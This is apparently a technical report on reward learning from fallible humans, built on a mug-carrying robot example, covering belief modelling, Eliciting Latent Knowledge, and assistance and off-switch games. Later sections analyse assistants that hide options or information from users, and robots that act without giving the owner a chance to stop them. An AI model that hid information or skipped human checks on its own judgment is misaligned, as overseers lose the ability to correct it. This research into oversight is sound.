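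## Does modelling the person's beliefs make the reward recoverable?

A robot has to know what a person believed to interpret their approval in light of those beliefs, and often it can observe only their behaviour. Suppose a robot has weighed a mug and knows it is full. The owner picks the mug up and carries it fast. Either the owner doesn't mind spills, or they do but think the mug is empty. At β = 0.1, both kinds of owner carry the mug fast with probability 0.65, so the act doesn't help the robot decide between them.

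It still matters that the robot considers both. Suppose half of all owners mind spills, and one in five mistakes a full mug for an empty one.

| The owner | Before | Chance of carrying the mug fast | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| minds spills and knows the mug is full | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| minds spills and thinks the mug is empty | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| doesn't mind spills | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The robot's belief that the owner minds spills falls from 0.5 to 0.23. It would have fallen to 0.11 if the robot had assumed that the owner knew what was in the mug. The robot should carry a full mug fast only when this belief is below 0.2, so allowing for the owner's possible mistake stops it from doing so.

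More observations help if the owner's mistakes vary from mug to mug. In that case, an owner who minds spills carries a full mug fast about 20% of the time, compared with 65% for one who doesn't mind. But an owner who is convinced that the blue mug never has coffee in it will carry it the same way whether or not they mind spills, so more trips with that mug don't help. The robot needs to see the owner's belief change. If the owner glances over the rim and slows down, they probably mind spills.

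*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a general formula for inferring a goal g and a series of beliefs b from a series of actions a, summing over the possible states s:

P(g, b | a) ∝ Σ_s P(g) × P(start) × Π_t (A_t × W_t × B_t)

P(start) is the probability of the first state and the first belief. For each step t, A_t is how likely a person with this goal and current belief is to take the action they took, W_t is how likely that action is to lead to the next state, and B_t is how likely that state is to give the person their next belief. The model behind B_t is essential because if beliefs could be anything, almost any goal could explain almost any action. The paper then assumes that the person knows the state. This suits a robot that can't see into the mug, but not one that has to allow for the owner's mistakes.

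### Inferring ignorance and temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) infers preferences together with two kinds of error. The agents it models can have false beliefs, which they update by Bayes' rule, and they can discount the future hyperbolically, dividing a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. A hyperbolic discounter may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. A "naive" agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a "sophisticated" agent does and avoids temptation.

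The program considers every combination, on a grid of values, of the agent's preferences, starting belief, discount rate, type, and noise level. It weights each combination by how well it predicts the agent's path through a small map of restaurants. In one case the agent takes a longer route to a vegetarian café and passes a closed noodle shop. It may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or it may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. If the agent didn't expect the noodle shop to be open, the path is no evidence of how much it likes noodles.

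Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. They asked 71 people to explain one of two paths in their own words, and the three most common explanations were also the three the model ranked highest. In another test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of 50 people agreed. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts.

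The first result is better evidence than the second, because with only 50 people, 54% can't be distinguished from an even split. The tests show that ordinary observers explain behaviour by ignorance and temptation, and that a program can do the same if somebody lists these errors for it. Neither result establishes that the inferences were correct, because the agent on the map had no real preferences to check them against. Evans and colleagues call for a standard other than human judgement.

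### Inferring how a person thinks the world works

A person can also know what is in the mug but be wrong about what will happen when they carry it. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer such beliefs by first giving people tasks whose reward is known. Suppose the robot asks the owner to bring a full mug without spilling, and the owner carries it fast. If the owner is trying to do as asked, they must believe that coffee stays in a fast-moving mug. When the robot later sees the owner rush with a full mug of their own accord, it has no reason to conclude that they like spills.

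The method searches for the transition probabilities under which the person's actions would have been close to optimal, then uses these in place of the real ones to infer rewards in new tasks. One known task isn't enough, because if the only task is to reach the table, a belief that every movement leads straight to the table would explain anything the person did. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also restrict the believed outcomes to ones that some action could really produce.

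The reward learning experiments used only simulated users, who moved around a grid of 49 squares with buttons that didn't do what the users thought. A standard method, which assumed that the users knew what the buttons did, failed to learn their rewards. The new method, which learned the users' beliefs about the buttons first, then learned their rewards accurately. A third method, which inferred the rewards and the beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the new method.

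Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. In the learned model of their beliefs, the game ran more slowly than the real one. An assistant used this model to work out where each player was trying to go next, and chose the action that would take the craft there under the real physics. With the assistant, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

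Nobody can check the players' beliefs directly, so Reddy and colleagues treat this improvement as evidence that the model had captured them. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the player believes. Reddy and colleagues also point out that people might know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much effort. The assistant would work equally well in that case, but telling the players about the physics wouldn't help them.

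### Why behaviour can't separate wishes from errors

The method that inferred everything at once failed for a deeper reason. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and the planner p is a function that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. An observer who sees only the policy π cannot rule out any pair for which p(R) = π.

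For every reward there is such a pair, because the planner can simply ignore the reward and produce π. Suppose an owner always carries full mugs upright and empty ones fast. All of these pairs predict that behaviour perfectly:

| How the owner plans | What the owner wants |
|---|---|
| chooses the best action | the usual rewards, with −20 for a spill |
| chooses the worst action | the usual rewards with every sign reversed |
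| behaves this way whatever the reward | nothing, since every reward is 0 |
| chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the owner in fact does, 0 for anything else |

False beliefs produce the same problem. Suppose an owner gets 10 for carrying a full mug fast and −20 for carrying an empty one fast, but always mistakes full mugs for empty ones and vice versa. Like the real owner, this owner carries full mugs upright and empty ones fast. A robot that adopted this reward and knew what was in each mug would carry full mugs fast and empty ones upright, earning −8 on average under the real owner's reward.

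Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so further observation can't help. Acting cautiously doesn't protect the robot from high regret either. Regret is the difference between the best achievable return and the return that a policy earns. For any policy the robot chooses, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret. For example, with two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret is 2, and a robot that chooses by tossing a coin can still have an expected regret of 1.

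Choosing the simplest pair that fits the behaviour is unlikely to recover the person's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying p to R gives the policy in one short extra step, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy alone. The last two pairs in the table are nearly that simple, because a program that has the policy can construct them in a line or two. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic pair is more complex because it also has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so choosing the simplest pair can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

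The argument has a gap, which they acknowledge. A program's length depends on the programming language, and the right pair could be the shortest in a language designed to make it so. Their conclusion holds only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no settled definition. But a language that made human wishes and errors easy to express would itself contain the missing knowledge about people.

### What has to be added

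People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree about who has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions, which cannot be learned from any amount of observed behaviour. A robot needs some of these assumptions too, and its designers have to provide them. For example, people who look into a mug usually see what is in it, so nobody would seriously believe that the owner mistakes every full mug for an empty one. The robot can rule out that possibility if its designers give it this assumption.

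The Boltzmann model already assumes that people don't choose the worst option on purpose, because it requires β to be positive. Without that requirement, observed choices couldn't rule such people out, since changing β from 0.1 to −0.1 and reversing the sign of every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged. Evans and colleagues assume that all errors come from noise, false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting. Reddy and colleagues add data from tasks in which the experimenters supply the reward, but they still assume that the player is trying to do the task and that the player's beliefs don't change.

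*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people whose beliefs change as they learn, and shows that what the robot can recover depends on what it assumes about their learning. If the robot assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks to zero, it can learn which action is best by predicting that the person's latest action is the right one. Its total loss is then at most slightly more than the person's own. But no method can guarantee that the robot learns how much worse the other actions are, because such a person may come to choose the best action almost every time. If the robot instead assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational and that their estimates of the rewards converge to the true ones, it can infer the size of the rewards from how often the person chooses each action, provided it knows β and fixes the sum of the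 rewards.

The robot can also ask the owner whether they mind spills. The answer is still behaviour, so to interpret it the robot has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is much safer than most of those above, at least for questions about mugs.

### Features in place of whole states

The robot that modelled its evaluator in the previous section needed the probability that the evaluator assigned to every possible trajectory. People don't hold such beliefs, and nobody could write them down. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people think in terms of features such as "the coffee spilled". Their model has four parts:

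1. The ontology λ gives the strength of each feature in each trajectory.
2. The reward object R gives the value that the person places on each feature. A trajectory's return G is the sum of its feature strengths, each multiplied by its value.
3. The feature belief ε gives the strength that the person believes each feature to have, after a given observation.
4. The observation return G_O is the sum of these believed strengths, each multiplied by its value. This is the person's feedback.

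The robot knows λ and ε and receives G_O. It looks for values R that explain the feedback, then uses them with the true feature strengths to calculate G.

Suppose the owner across the room cares about three features: whether the mug arrives (worth 4), whether it arrives fast (worth 6) and whether the coffee spills (worth −30). These values give the usual returns of 4, 10 and −20.

| What the owner sees | Arrives | Fast | Spill | Feedback |
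|---|---|---|---|---|
| an upright trip | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a fast trip, with no view of the coffee | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −5 |
| a fast trip, with coffee running down the mug | 1 | 1 | 1 | −20 |

From the first two rows, the robot can learn only that the value of "fast" plus half the value of "spill" is −9. That would fit an owner who hates speed and doesn't mind spills, or one who loves spills. The third row separates the two values, because its extra half of a spill lowers the score by 15. A whole spill is therefore worth −30, and speed is worth 6. The robot can now score a fast trip with an empty mug at 10, although the owner has never been sure that nothing spilled on a fast trip.

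This works because the true features of that trip, (1, 1, 0), equal twice the second row minus the third. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes whenever the features of every possible trajectory are a weighted sum of feature beliefs in this way. In general, the ambiguity is

Λ(ker E ∩ V)

where E is the matrix of feature beliefs, Λ is the matrix of true feature strengths, and V is the set of reward objects that the robot considers possible. It contains every change to the values that the person's feedback can't reveal but that would alter the return of some trajectory. The earlier theorem about beliefs over trajectories is a special case.

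In one example, a person evaluates computer code and cares about four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. A return function that rewards vulnerabilities then fits the scores as well as the true one does. If the evaluator also scores a fifth piece and notices the vulnerability in it, the ambiguity disappears. The evaluator still misjudges the earlier piece, but a robot with a model of this blind spot can correct for it.

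The correction is only as accurate as the robot's model of the blind spot. If the robot thinks the owner gives the unseen spill a strength of 0.3 when the true strength is 0.5, it infers −21.4 for a spill and −2.6 for speed. It then values a fast trip with an empty mug at 1.4 and carries every mug upright.

### Covering a model that nobody can write down

Nobody has a list of the features that a person uses, so Lang and Forré ask when the robot can use a different model instead of the person's true one. One model covers another if, for every reward object in the second, the first contains a reward object that gives the same return for every trajectory and the same feedback for every observation. If a model covers the person's true model and has no ambiguity, the robot can use it to infer the correct return. The covering model is always at least as ambiguous as the true one.

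A model covers the person's model if a linear ontology translation connects them, meaning that a single matrix turns the model's features into the person's features, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. Suppose the robot represents "arrives", "fast with a full mug" and "fast with an empty mug". Adding the last two gives the owner's "fast", and "fast with a full mug" alone gives "spill". An owner who sees a fast trip and thinks the mug is equally likely to be full or empty has beliefs of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 about the robot's features. The same matrix turns these into 1, 1 and 0.5, which is the second row of the table. Bobu and colleagues' matrix F also translated the robot's summary into the person's, but F had to reproduce the person's mistakes from the robot's view of the facts, whereas here the robot represents the facts and the mistakes separately.

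Lang and Forré's main example has a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. Pressing while the hand is over the button earns a reward of 1. The evaluator looks from below, so different positions can look the same, but the evaluator can see when the hand presses. Turning or reflecting the whole scene doesn't change the evaluator's features, so they distinguish only three arrangements: the hand on the button, next to it, or diagonally opposite.

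A robot that represents all 16 positions can cover this evaluator's model if it considers only rewards for pressing that stay the same when the scene is turned or reflected. Three observations then determine the three unknown values one after another. Without the restriction, the robot could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one position and subtract 1 in its mirror image. The evaluator can't tell the two positions apart, so the changes would cancel in all the feedback. The inference works here only because the robot knows from the start what the evaluator doesn't care about.

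### A proposal that uses large neural networks

For realistic tasks, Lang and Forré propose taking the features from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data. Its internal activations on the full trajectory serve as the ontology. The robot never needs to find the translation, and they cite research on sparse autoencoders as a reason to expect that a suitable one exists. Sparse autoencoders use a linear map to turn a network's activations into features that people can interpret.

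The robot also needs activations that stand for the person's beliefs, and Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal. They suggest three sources:

- If the person's view simply lacks some information, the same network can process only what the person saw.
- If the person also lacks skill, a prompt or further training could make the network process the observation as a typical evaluator would.
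- An earlier and less capable version of the network might have the same blind spots as the person.

The robot then fits one weight per activation to the person's feedback, using the activations that represent the person's beliefs. It calculates the return by applying the same weights to the activations on the full trajectory. In the first case, this is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is trained on what the person saw and is applied to the whole trajectory only afterwards.

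Lang and Forré ran no experiments, describe the proposal as preliminary, and point out several ways it could fail. A prompt may change what a network writes without changing its activations, and other researchers have found that activations can indicate the truth of a statement even when the output is false. The network must also be able to recognise everything the person cares about, so it can't supply the feature "this proof is correct" if it can't check the proof. When people compare options instead of giving scores, the guarantee no longer holds exactly. The evaluator also has to notice each kind of fault at least occasionally. If an owner has never seen a spill, the robot can't learn from their feedback how bad a spill is, however large the network.

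### Correcting the belief

A robot could instead try to make the person's belief accurate, so that it can take their choices at face value. In *Assisted Perception* (2020), an assistant stands between the user and the sensors. It receives the true observation, updates its own belief b, and then chooses which observation õ to show the user. It picks the one that minimises

D_KL(b(s | o) ‖ b̂_H(s | õ))

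where b̂_H is its model of the user's belief, and D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The user acts on what they are shown, and the assistant uses these actions to improve its model of the user.

Suppose the robot has weighed a mug and can show its owner either "steam" or "no steam". If the owner interprets steam as the robot's planner did, their belief that the mug is full becomes 0.857 after "steam" and 0.308 after "no steam". If the mug is full, the belief's divergence from the truth is 0.15 after "steam" and 1.18 after "no steam". The robot therefore shows steam to bring the owner's belief closer to the truth, even if its camera has just detected none and the picture is false.

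A single picture may not be enough. For an empty mug, the best one is "no steam", but the owner, like the robot's planner, needs two such reports before preferring a fast trip. The method therefore requires the robot to know the facts better than the owner does and to have pictures that can convey them. The robot doesn't need to know the reward, but it does need a model of how the owner's belief responds to each picture, so the method still depends on modelling beliefs. An owner who notices that the robot shows steam that isn't there will respond differently, and the model will be wrong until the robot relearns it.

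### Asking the machine what it knows

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a "reporter", a second program that reads a machine's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner could ask whether the mug is full and would then judge each trip knowing what had happened, so the robot wouldn't need a model of the owner's beliefs. But the reporter would need to connect the robot's internal variables with the owner's concepts, which is the pointers problem again.

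People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they can check. Suppose the owner trains it with glass mugs. One possible reporter reports what the robot knows about the contents. Another reports what the owner would believe after watching. Both answer every question about glass mugs correctly, so training can't distinguish them. With an opaque mug, the second reporter repeats the owner's mistake. As with wishes and errors, preferring the simpler program doesn't reliably help, because predicting the owner's answer may be easier than translating the robot's knowledge.

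Researchers have since found patterns in language models' activations that track whether a statement is true. Lang and Forré mention these as steps towards lie detectors for AI, while noting that others interpret the findings differently. Lang and Forré's own proposal needs both kinds of reporter, one that uses the robot's knowledge to describe what happened and one that simulates the person to interpret the feedback. The second is the program that Christiano, Cotra and Xu most want to avoid. The two must stay separate, because if the simulation includes the fact that the opaque mug was full when the owner didn't know this, the robot will again mistake the owner's ignorance for a wish.

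## What changes when each side knows something the other does not?

A robot that has weighed a mug knows what is in it, and the owner knows whether a spill would matter. The robot needs both facts to carry the mug well. An owner who wants the mug carried well therefore has a reason to show the robot what they want, and the robot has a reason to tell the owner what it found. Most of the methods so far leave this out, because they only interpret the owner's behavior and assume it stays the same whatever the robot does. To plan for this exchange, researchers treat the person and the robot as two players in one game.

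### From a hidden goal to a shared game

In 2014, Fern and colleagues described the hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which the robot observes the world and the person's actions but not the person's goal. The person pursues that goal by a fixed rule, so the robot can treat the person as part of its environment. The planners that kept a belief over a pedestrian's destination worked in much the same way.

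In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled the person as a second player. In their cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, both players see the state of the world, act, and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. An assistance game is a game in which a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows.

Sharing the reward gives the person a reason to teach the robot. Suppose the owner carries one empty mug while the robot watches, and the robot then carries five full ones. Both can see what is in every mug, and the robot thinks the owner is equally likely to mind spills or not. An owner acting alone would carry the empty mug fast in either case, so the robot learns nothing and carries the full mugs upright, for a total of 10 + 5 × 4 = 30. Now suppose owners who mind spills carry the empty mug upright to show it, and the robot expects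 this. This lowers their total by 6, to 24. Owners who don't mind still carry the empty mug fast, so the robot carries the full mugs fast too, for a total of 60. The average total rises from 30 to 42.

A planner can find such pairs of strategies by turning the game into a POMDP. The hidden state combines the state of the world with the person's reward. Each action has two parts: what the robot does, and a rule that gives the person's action under every possible reward. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a person who wants either a sandwich or tomato soup. One possible rule is to prepare bread for a sandwich and tomatoes for soup. The number of actions in the POMDP is

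|A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|

where A_H and A_R are the sets of actions for the person and the robot, and Θ is the set of possible rewards. Each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing, so two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 actions. Ten recipes would give more than four million.

Malik and colleagues avoided trying all these rules. Their planner works backwards from the end of the task, so at each step it has already computed how the robot would respond to anything the person does. Because the person sees the state and knows the reward, the planner can compute their best action under each reward and discard the rest. Only the robot's four actions are left to try, and the plan is still optimal. The method also works for a Boltzmann-rational person, if the planner weights the person's actions by their probabilities. It made exact planners several orders of magnitude faster. In the larger games they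 could then solve, the person sometimes chose a worse action because it was a clearer signal, and the robot understood it as one.

### When neither side sees everything

Malik and colleagues' shortcut works only if the person sees the whole state. If the owner can't see into the mug, the planner can't compute the owner's best action from the state and the reward alone.

The general model for this situation is the decentralised POMDP, in which several agents share a reward but each acts on its own observations. An agent can't plan with only a belief about the state, because the right action also depends on what the others have seen and will do. With three actions and two observations, one agent has more than 14 million possible four-step plans, so two agents have about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs of plans. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best pair is NEXP-hard, so no algorithm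 can do it in polynomial time for every problem. Solving an ordinary POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which is probably easier.

The interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, describes a problem from one agent's point of view. The hidden state includes the other agent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent. For example, the robot may know that the mug is full, think that the owner believes it is empty, and think that the owner doesn't know the robot has weighed it. This nesting could go on forever, so the designer has to stop it at some depth.

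*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a decentralised POMDP with two players, a person and an assistant, in which only the person knows the shared reward.

| Model | Who sees what | Who knows the reward | How hard it is to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-goal Markov decision process | the robot sees everything except the goal | the person | as a POMDP |
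| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | both see the world | the person | as a POMDP with a huge set of actions, which Malik and colleagues' method shrinks |
| Decentralised POMDP | each has its own observations | everyone | NEXP-hard |
| Interactive POMDP | each has its own observations | each agent knows its own, and may be unsure of the others' | at least as hard as a POMDP, and harder with deeper nesting |
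| Partially observable assistance game | each has its own observations | the person | NEXP-hard |

### Would a helpful robot ever hide something?

Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant sometimes has reason to withhold information from a person whose goals it shares. They define withholding by comparing signals. Signal A is at most as informative as signal B if a random rule, the same in every state, can turn B into A.

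The steam camera detects steam for 60% of full mugs and 10% of empty ones. Suppose somebody covers its screen half the times it would show steam, so that it appears to show none. The screen then shows steam for only 30% of full mugs and 5% of empty ones. Dropping half the camera's steam reports turns its signal into the screen's. The screen is strictly less informative because no rule can reverse this: it would have to turn each report of steam on the screen into a camera report of steam with probability 2, which is impossible.

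An action interferes with observations if some other action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but gives the person a more informative signal. Emmons and colleagues don't call this deception, because a person who knows the robot's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though with less certainty. The robot's motive also differs, because it gains only if the person does, whereas in deceptive inflation it gains from looking better than it is.

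Often the best assistant reveals everything. In one example, an assistant installs CUDA with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and earns 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, the user runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and earns 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that if the person plays optimally and can work out everything the assistant observes, the assistant never needs to interfere with what the person observes.

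An assistant with private information may have to hide options from a user in order to help. In one example, a user lists which of ten CUDA versions are available and picks one to install. Only some are compatible with the other software, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. If five versions are available and two are compatible, a user who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant removes the incompatible versions, the user always succeeds, even without knowing that the assistant edited the list. Every optimal pair of strategies in this game involves removing versions.

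### Single actions and whole policies

This result arises because hiding something can itself convey information. The result seems to contradict a basic theorem of decision theory, that free information never makes a single decision-maker worse off.

Suppose the owner is about to carry a mug and sees one report from the steam camera on a screen. One report isn't enough to justify carrying the mug fast, so the owner carries it upright and earns 4. The robot has weighed the mug and can blank the screen. If it does so exactly when the mug is full, and the owner knows this, the owner carries the mug upright when the screen is blank and fast otherwise, and earns an average of 7. Each blank screen removes a camera report, but the robot's policy lets the owner work out exactly what is in the mug, which the camera did not.

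Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, assuming that the person knows the policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies that avoids interference in this sense. If the robot's policy were less informative than another with the same effects on the world, the robot could switch to the more informative one. The person could then blur the new signal with the random rule and act as before, so the pair would do just as well. This argument fails for single actions because replacing each blank screen with a camera report would erase the robot's message.

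Oddly, the definition counts leaving a locked door alone as interference if the assistant knows it is locked, because trying the handle would show the person that it is. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable pair of strategies exists. The other two incentives for interference arise when the person doesn't follow their strategy in such a pair.

### Finding out what the person wants

In the second case, the assistant hides information to learn the person's preferences. A user chooses between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built around GPUs or CPUs, and a little about whether a CPU is made by AMD or Intel. The user's choice now earns at most 1. The assistant will later choose a computer for them, and that choice earns 10 if the computer is the right type and 0 if not.

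Suppose both available computers have CPUs, and each preference is equally likely. If the assistant shows the list as it is, the user picks their favourite CPU and earns 1. The assistant learns nothing about the user's GPU preference and has to guess later, which earns another 5 on average. If the assistant instead makes one computer look like a GPU machine, the user's choice reveals their GPU preference. The user then gets their favourite CPU only half the time, for an average of 0.5, but the assistant later chooses the right GPU and earns 10. The average total rises from 6 to 10.5.

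This works even if the user knows what the assistant is doing. The GPU machine on the list might be real, so a user who wants a GPU has no reason to pick the other machine. An honest strategy in which the user picks the first computer to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU" would also earn 10.5. But the user and the assistant would have to agree on this code in advance, and the user would have to ignore which computer they preferred.

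### Making a choice easier

The third incentive can arise even when neither side has private information. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show a full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which identifies only the better setting. After reading the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average.

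If the user is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the summary leads to an average of

4 × e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1) = 3.93

and the manual to

½ × 7 × e⁷ / (e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e / (e + 1) = 3.86

With the summary, the user picks the wrong setting 1.8% of the time. With the manual, the user almost never picks the wrong setting when the choice matters most (the better setting is worth 7), but does so 27% of the time when it matters least (the better setting is worth 1).

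The summary's advantage is small, and the manual is better for less reliable users, those with a β below about 0.77. At β = 0.1, the manual gives 2.60, compared with 2.39 for the summary. Such a user makes many mistakes either way and benefits from knowing when the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that people misread long manuals more often, but the calculation does not include length, because errors in the Boltzmann model depend only on how far apart the values are. An experiment with people would be needed to tell whether real users choose better with summaries.

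### How much should the robot hide?

In their own experiment, Emmons and colleagues simulate a person choosing one of five products, each worth the sum of two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The person sees the first number for every product, and the assistant sees the second for some of them. The assistant can hide products, and it does best to hide those whose second number it expects to be lowest. By hiding products, the assistant passes on what it knows, but it also removes products the person may have had good reason to choose.

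The paper reports the trends from 30,000 simulated trials per setting. For two extreme kinds of person, the averages can be calculated from the rules. This table gives those averages for an assistant that sees the second number for two products.

| Products hidden | Person who picks at random | Person who picks the best they can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
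| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For the random chooser, the assistant should hide all but one product and so make the choice itself, although it knows less than the person. For the reliable chooser, it should hide one product, which gains only 0.02. The simulations show the same pattern. They also show that an assistant should hide more when it has more private information, and nothing when it has none.

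If the assistant can freely tell the person everything it has observed, it no longer needs to hide anything to convey what it knows. If the person can also freely tell the assistant what they want, the assistant no longer needs to disguise the options to learn their preferences. When they share everything, the game becomes an ordinary POMDP, which is easier to solve. The summary is still better than the manual at β = 1, because that user's problem was not caused by a lack of information.

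Emmons and colleagues don't expect messages to solve the problem completely in practice, because people need time to read them and may misunderstand them. They suggest that an assistant should say when it has hidden something and let the user override it. That seems a sensible rule for the edited list of CUDA versions, where a short note would take almost no effort.

### Going ahead without permission

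Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the off-switch game in 2017 to study when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to allow the action or press the switch. If the person is rational and sees everything that matters, waiting is never worse than the other two options. In 2024, Garber and colleagues gave the robot and the person different observations, and found that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person may do better to act at once.

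Suppose a robot has weighed a mug and can either carry it fast or switch off, and switching off scores 0. Half the mugs are full, half the owners mind spills, and the owner can't see into the mug. If the robot always waits for the owner to decide, owners who don't mind spills let it go ahead and score 10. Owners who do mind expect −5 from letting it go ahead, so they switch it off and score 0, even when the mug is empty. The average score is 5.

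The robot does better if it waits only when the mug is full. It carries empty mugs fast without waiting, which earns 10 with every owner. When the mug is full, owners who mind spills stop the robot and the others let it go ahead, for an average of 5. The overall average is 7.5, as much as the robot and owner could earn if both knew everything. No strategy that always gives the owner a chance to press the switch does as well. But if the robot can say "it's empty" and the owner believes it, the robot can wait every time and still earn 7.5.

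Whether the robot should act without waiting for its owner depends on how accurately it can weigh the mug. If a mug it takes for empty is full with probability e, acting at once is worth 10 − 15e. Always waiting is worth 5, so acting at once is better only when e is below one third. A robot that wrongly trusts a broken gripper will underestimate e, and it will act without waiting in exactly the cases where the owner should have stopped it.

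### Can the two players learn to play well?

AssistanceZero (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks and search to help a person build things in the game Minecraft without being told what they are building. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and Malik and colleagues' method as working well in tests but lacking a proof that they learn to play optimally. The paper provides the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee.

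In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' version, the game repeats for T rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees only that action and responds, and both see the reward. Assistance regret is the gap between what the two earn and what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. With ten preferences and five actions each, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵, or about 30 billion, such pairs. They prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best pair's reward, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Their algorithms reach this fraction in the long run.

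The person and the assistant may need many rounds to reduce their shortfall. The total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average shortfall per round requires sixteen times as many rounds. If the two begin with a shared code that translates sequences of the person's actions into strategies for the assistant, halving it requires only four times as many.

The guarantee requires a lot of the person, who must also run a learning algorithm that finds a good joint strategy, plays the person's half of it, and changes it rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant must also see the reward after every round. For a delivery robot, that would mean seeing how satisfied its owner was with each delivery, which would already solve much of the problem in this report.

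### What if the person is playing a different game?

Most of these results assume that both players start with the same probabilities and that the person follows a strategy matched to the robot's. Neither assumption is likely to hold in a kitchen, where nobody has told the owner what the robot believes about people who mind spills.

A mismatch between the owner's code and the robot's can greatly reduce the payoff. In the game with one empty mug and five full ones, the opposite code works equally well. Owners who don't mind spills could carry the empty mug upright, and the others could carry it fast, for the same average of 42. But if the owner uses the original code and the robot uses the opposite one, the robot carries full mugs fast for the owners who mind spills and upright for those who don't. The average falls to −33, compared with 30 when there is no code. With the blank screen, an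 owner who takes blank to mean "empty" gets −8 instead of 7.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, offer a partial answer by building the code out of ordinary behaviour. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each will add one more, the person first. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot takes the person's move literally, assuming that someone who wants the tall shape is equally likely to place the first block at the side or on top. A block at the side then only doubles the odds of the wide shape. If the robot began with a probability of 0.2 for the wide shape, it now has 0.33, so it puts its own block on top and builds the tall one. Whenever the starting probability is below one third, no move by the person will produce the wide shape.

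A person who thinks about how the robot will react would start the tall shape with the block on top, since this is clearer and takes no extra effort. A robot that expects this can take a block at the side to mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of such reasoning, which is also quick to compute, gives the best possible pair of strategies whenever each goal has its own signal and signalling takes no extra effort. But the person has to be fairly reliable. By the paper's formulas, if β is 1 in the robot's model of itself, a block at the side raises the probability of the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.95 when the person's β is 10, but only to 0.31 when it is 1.

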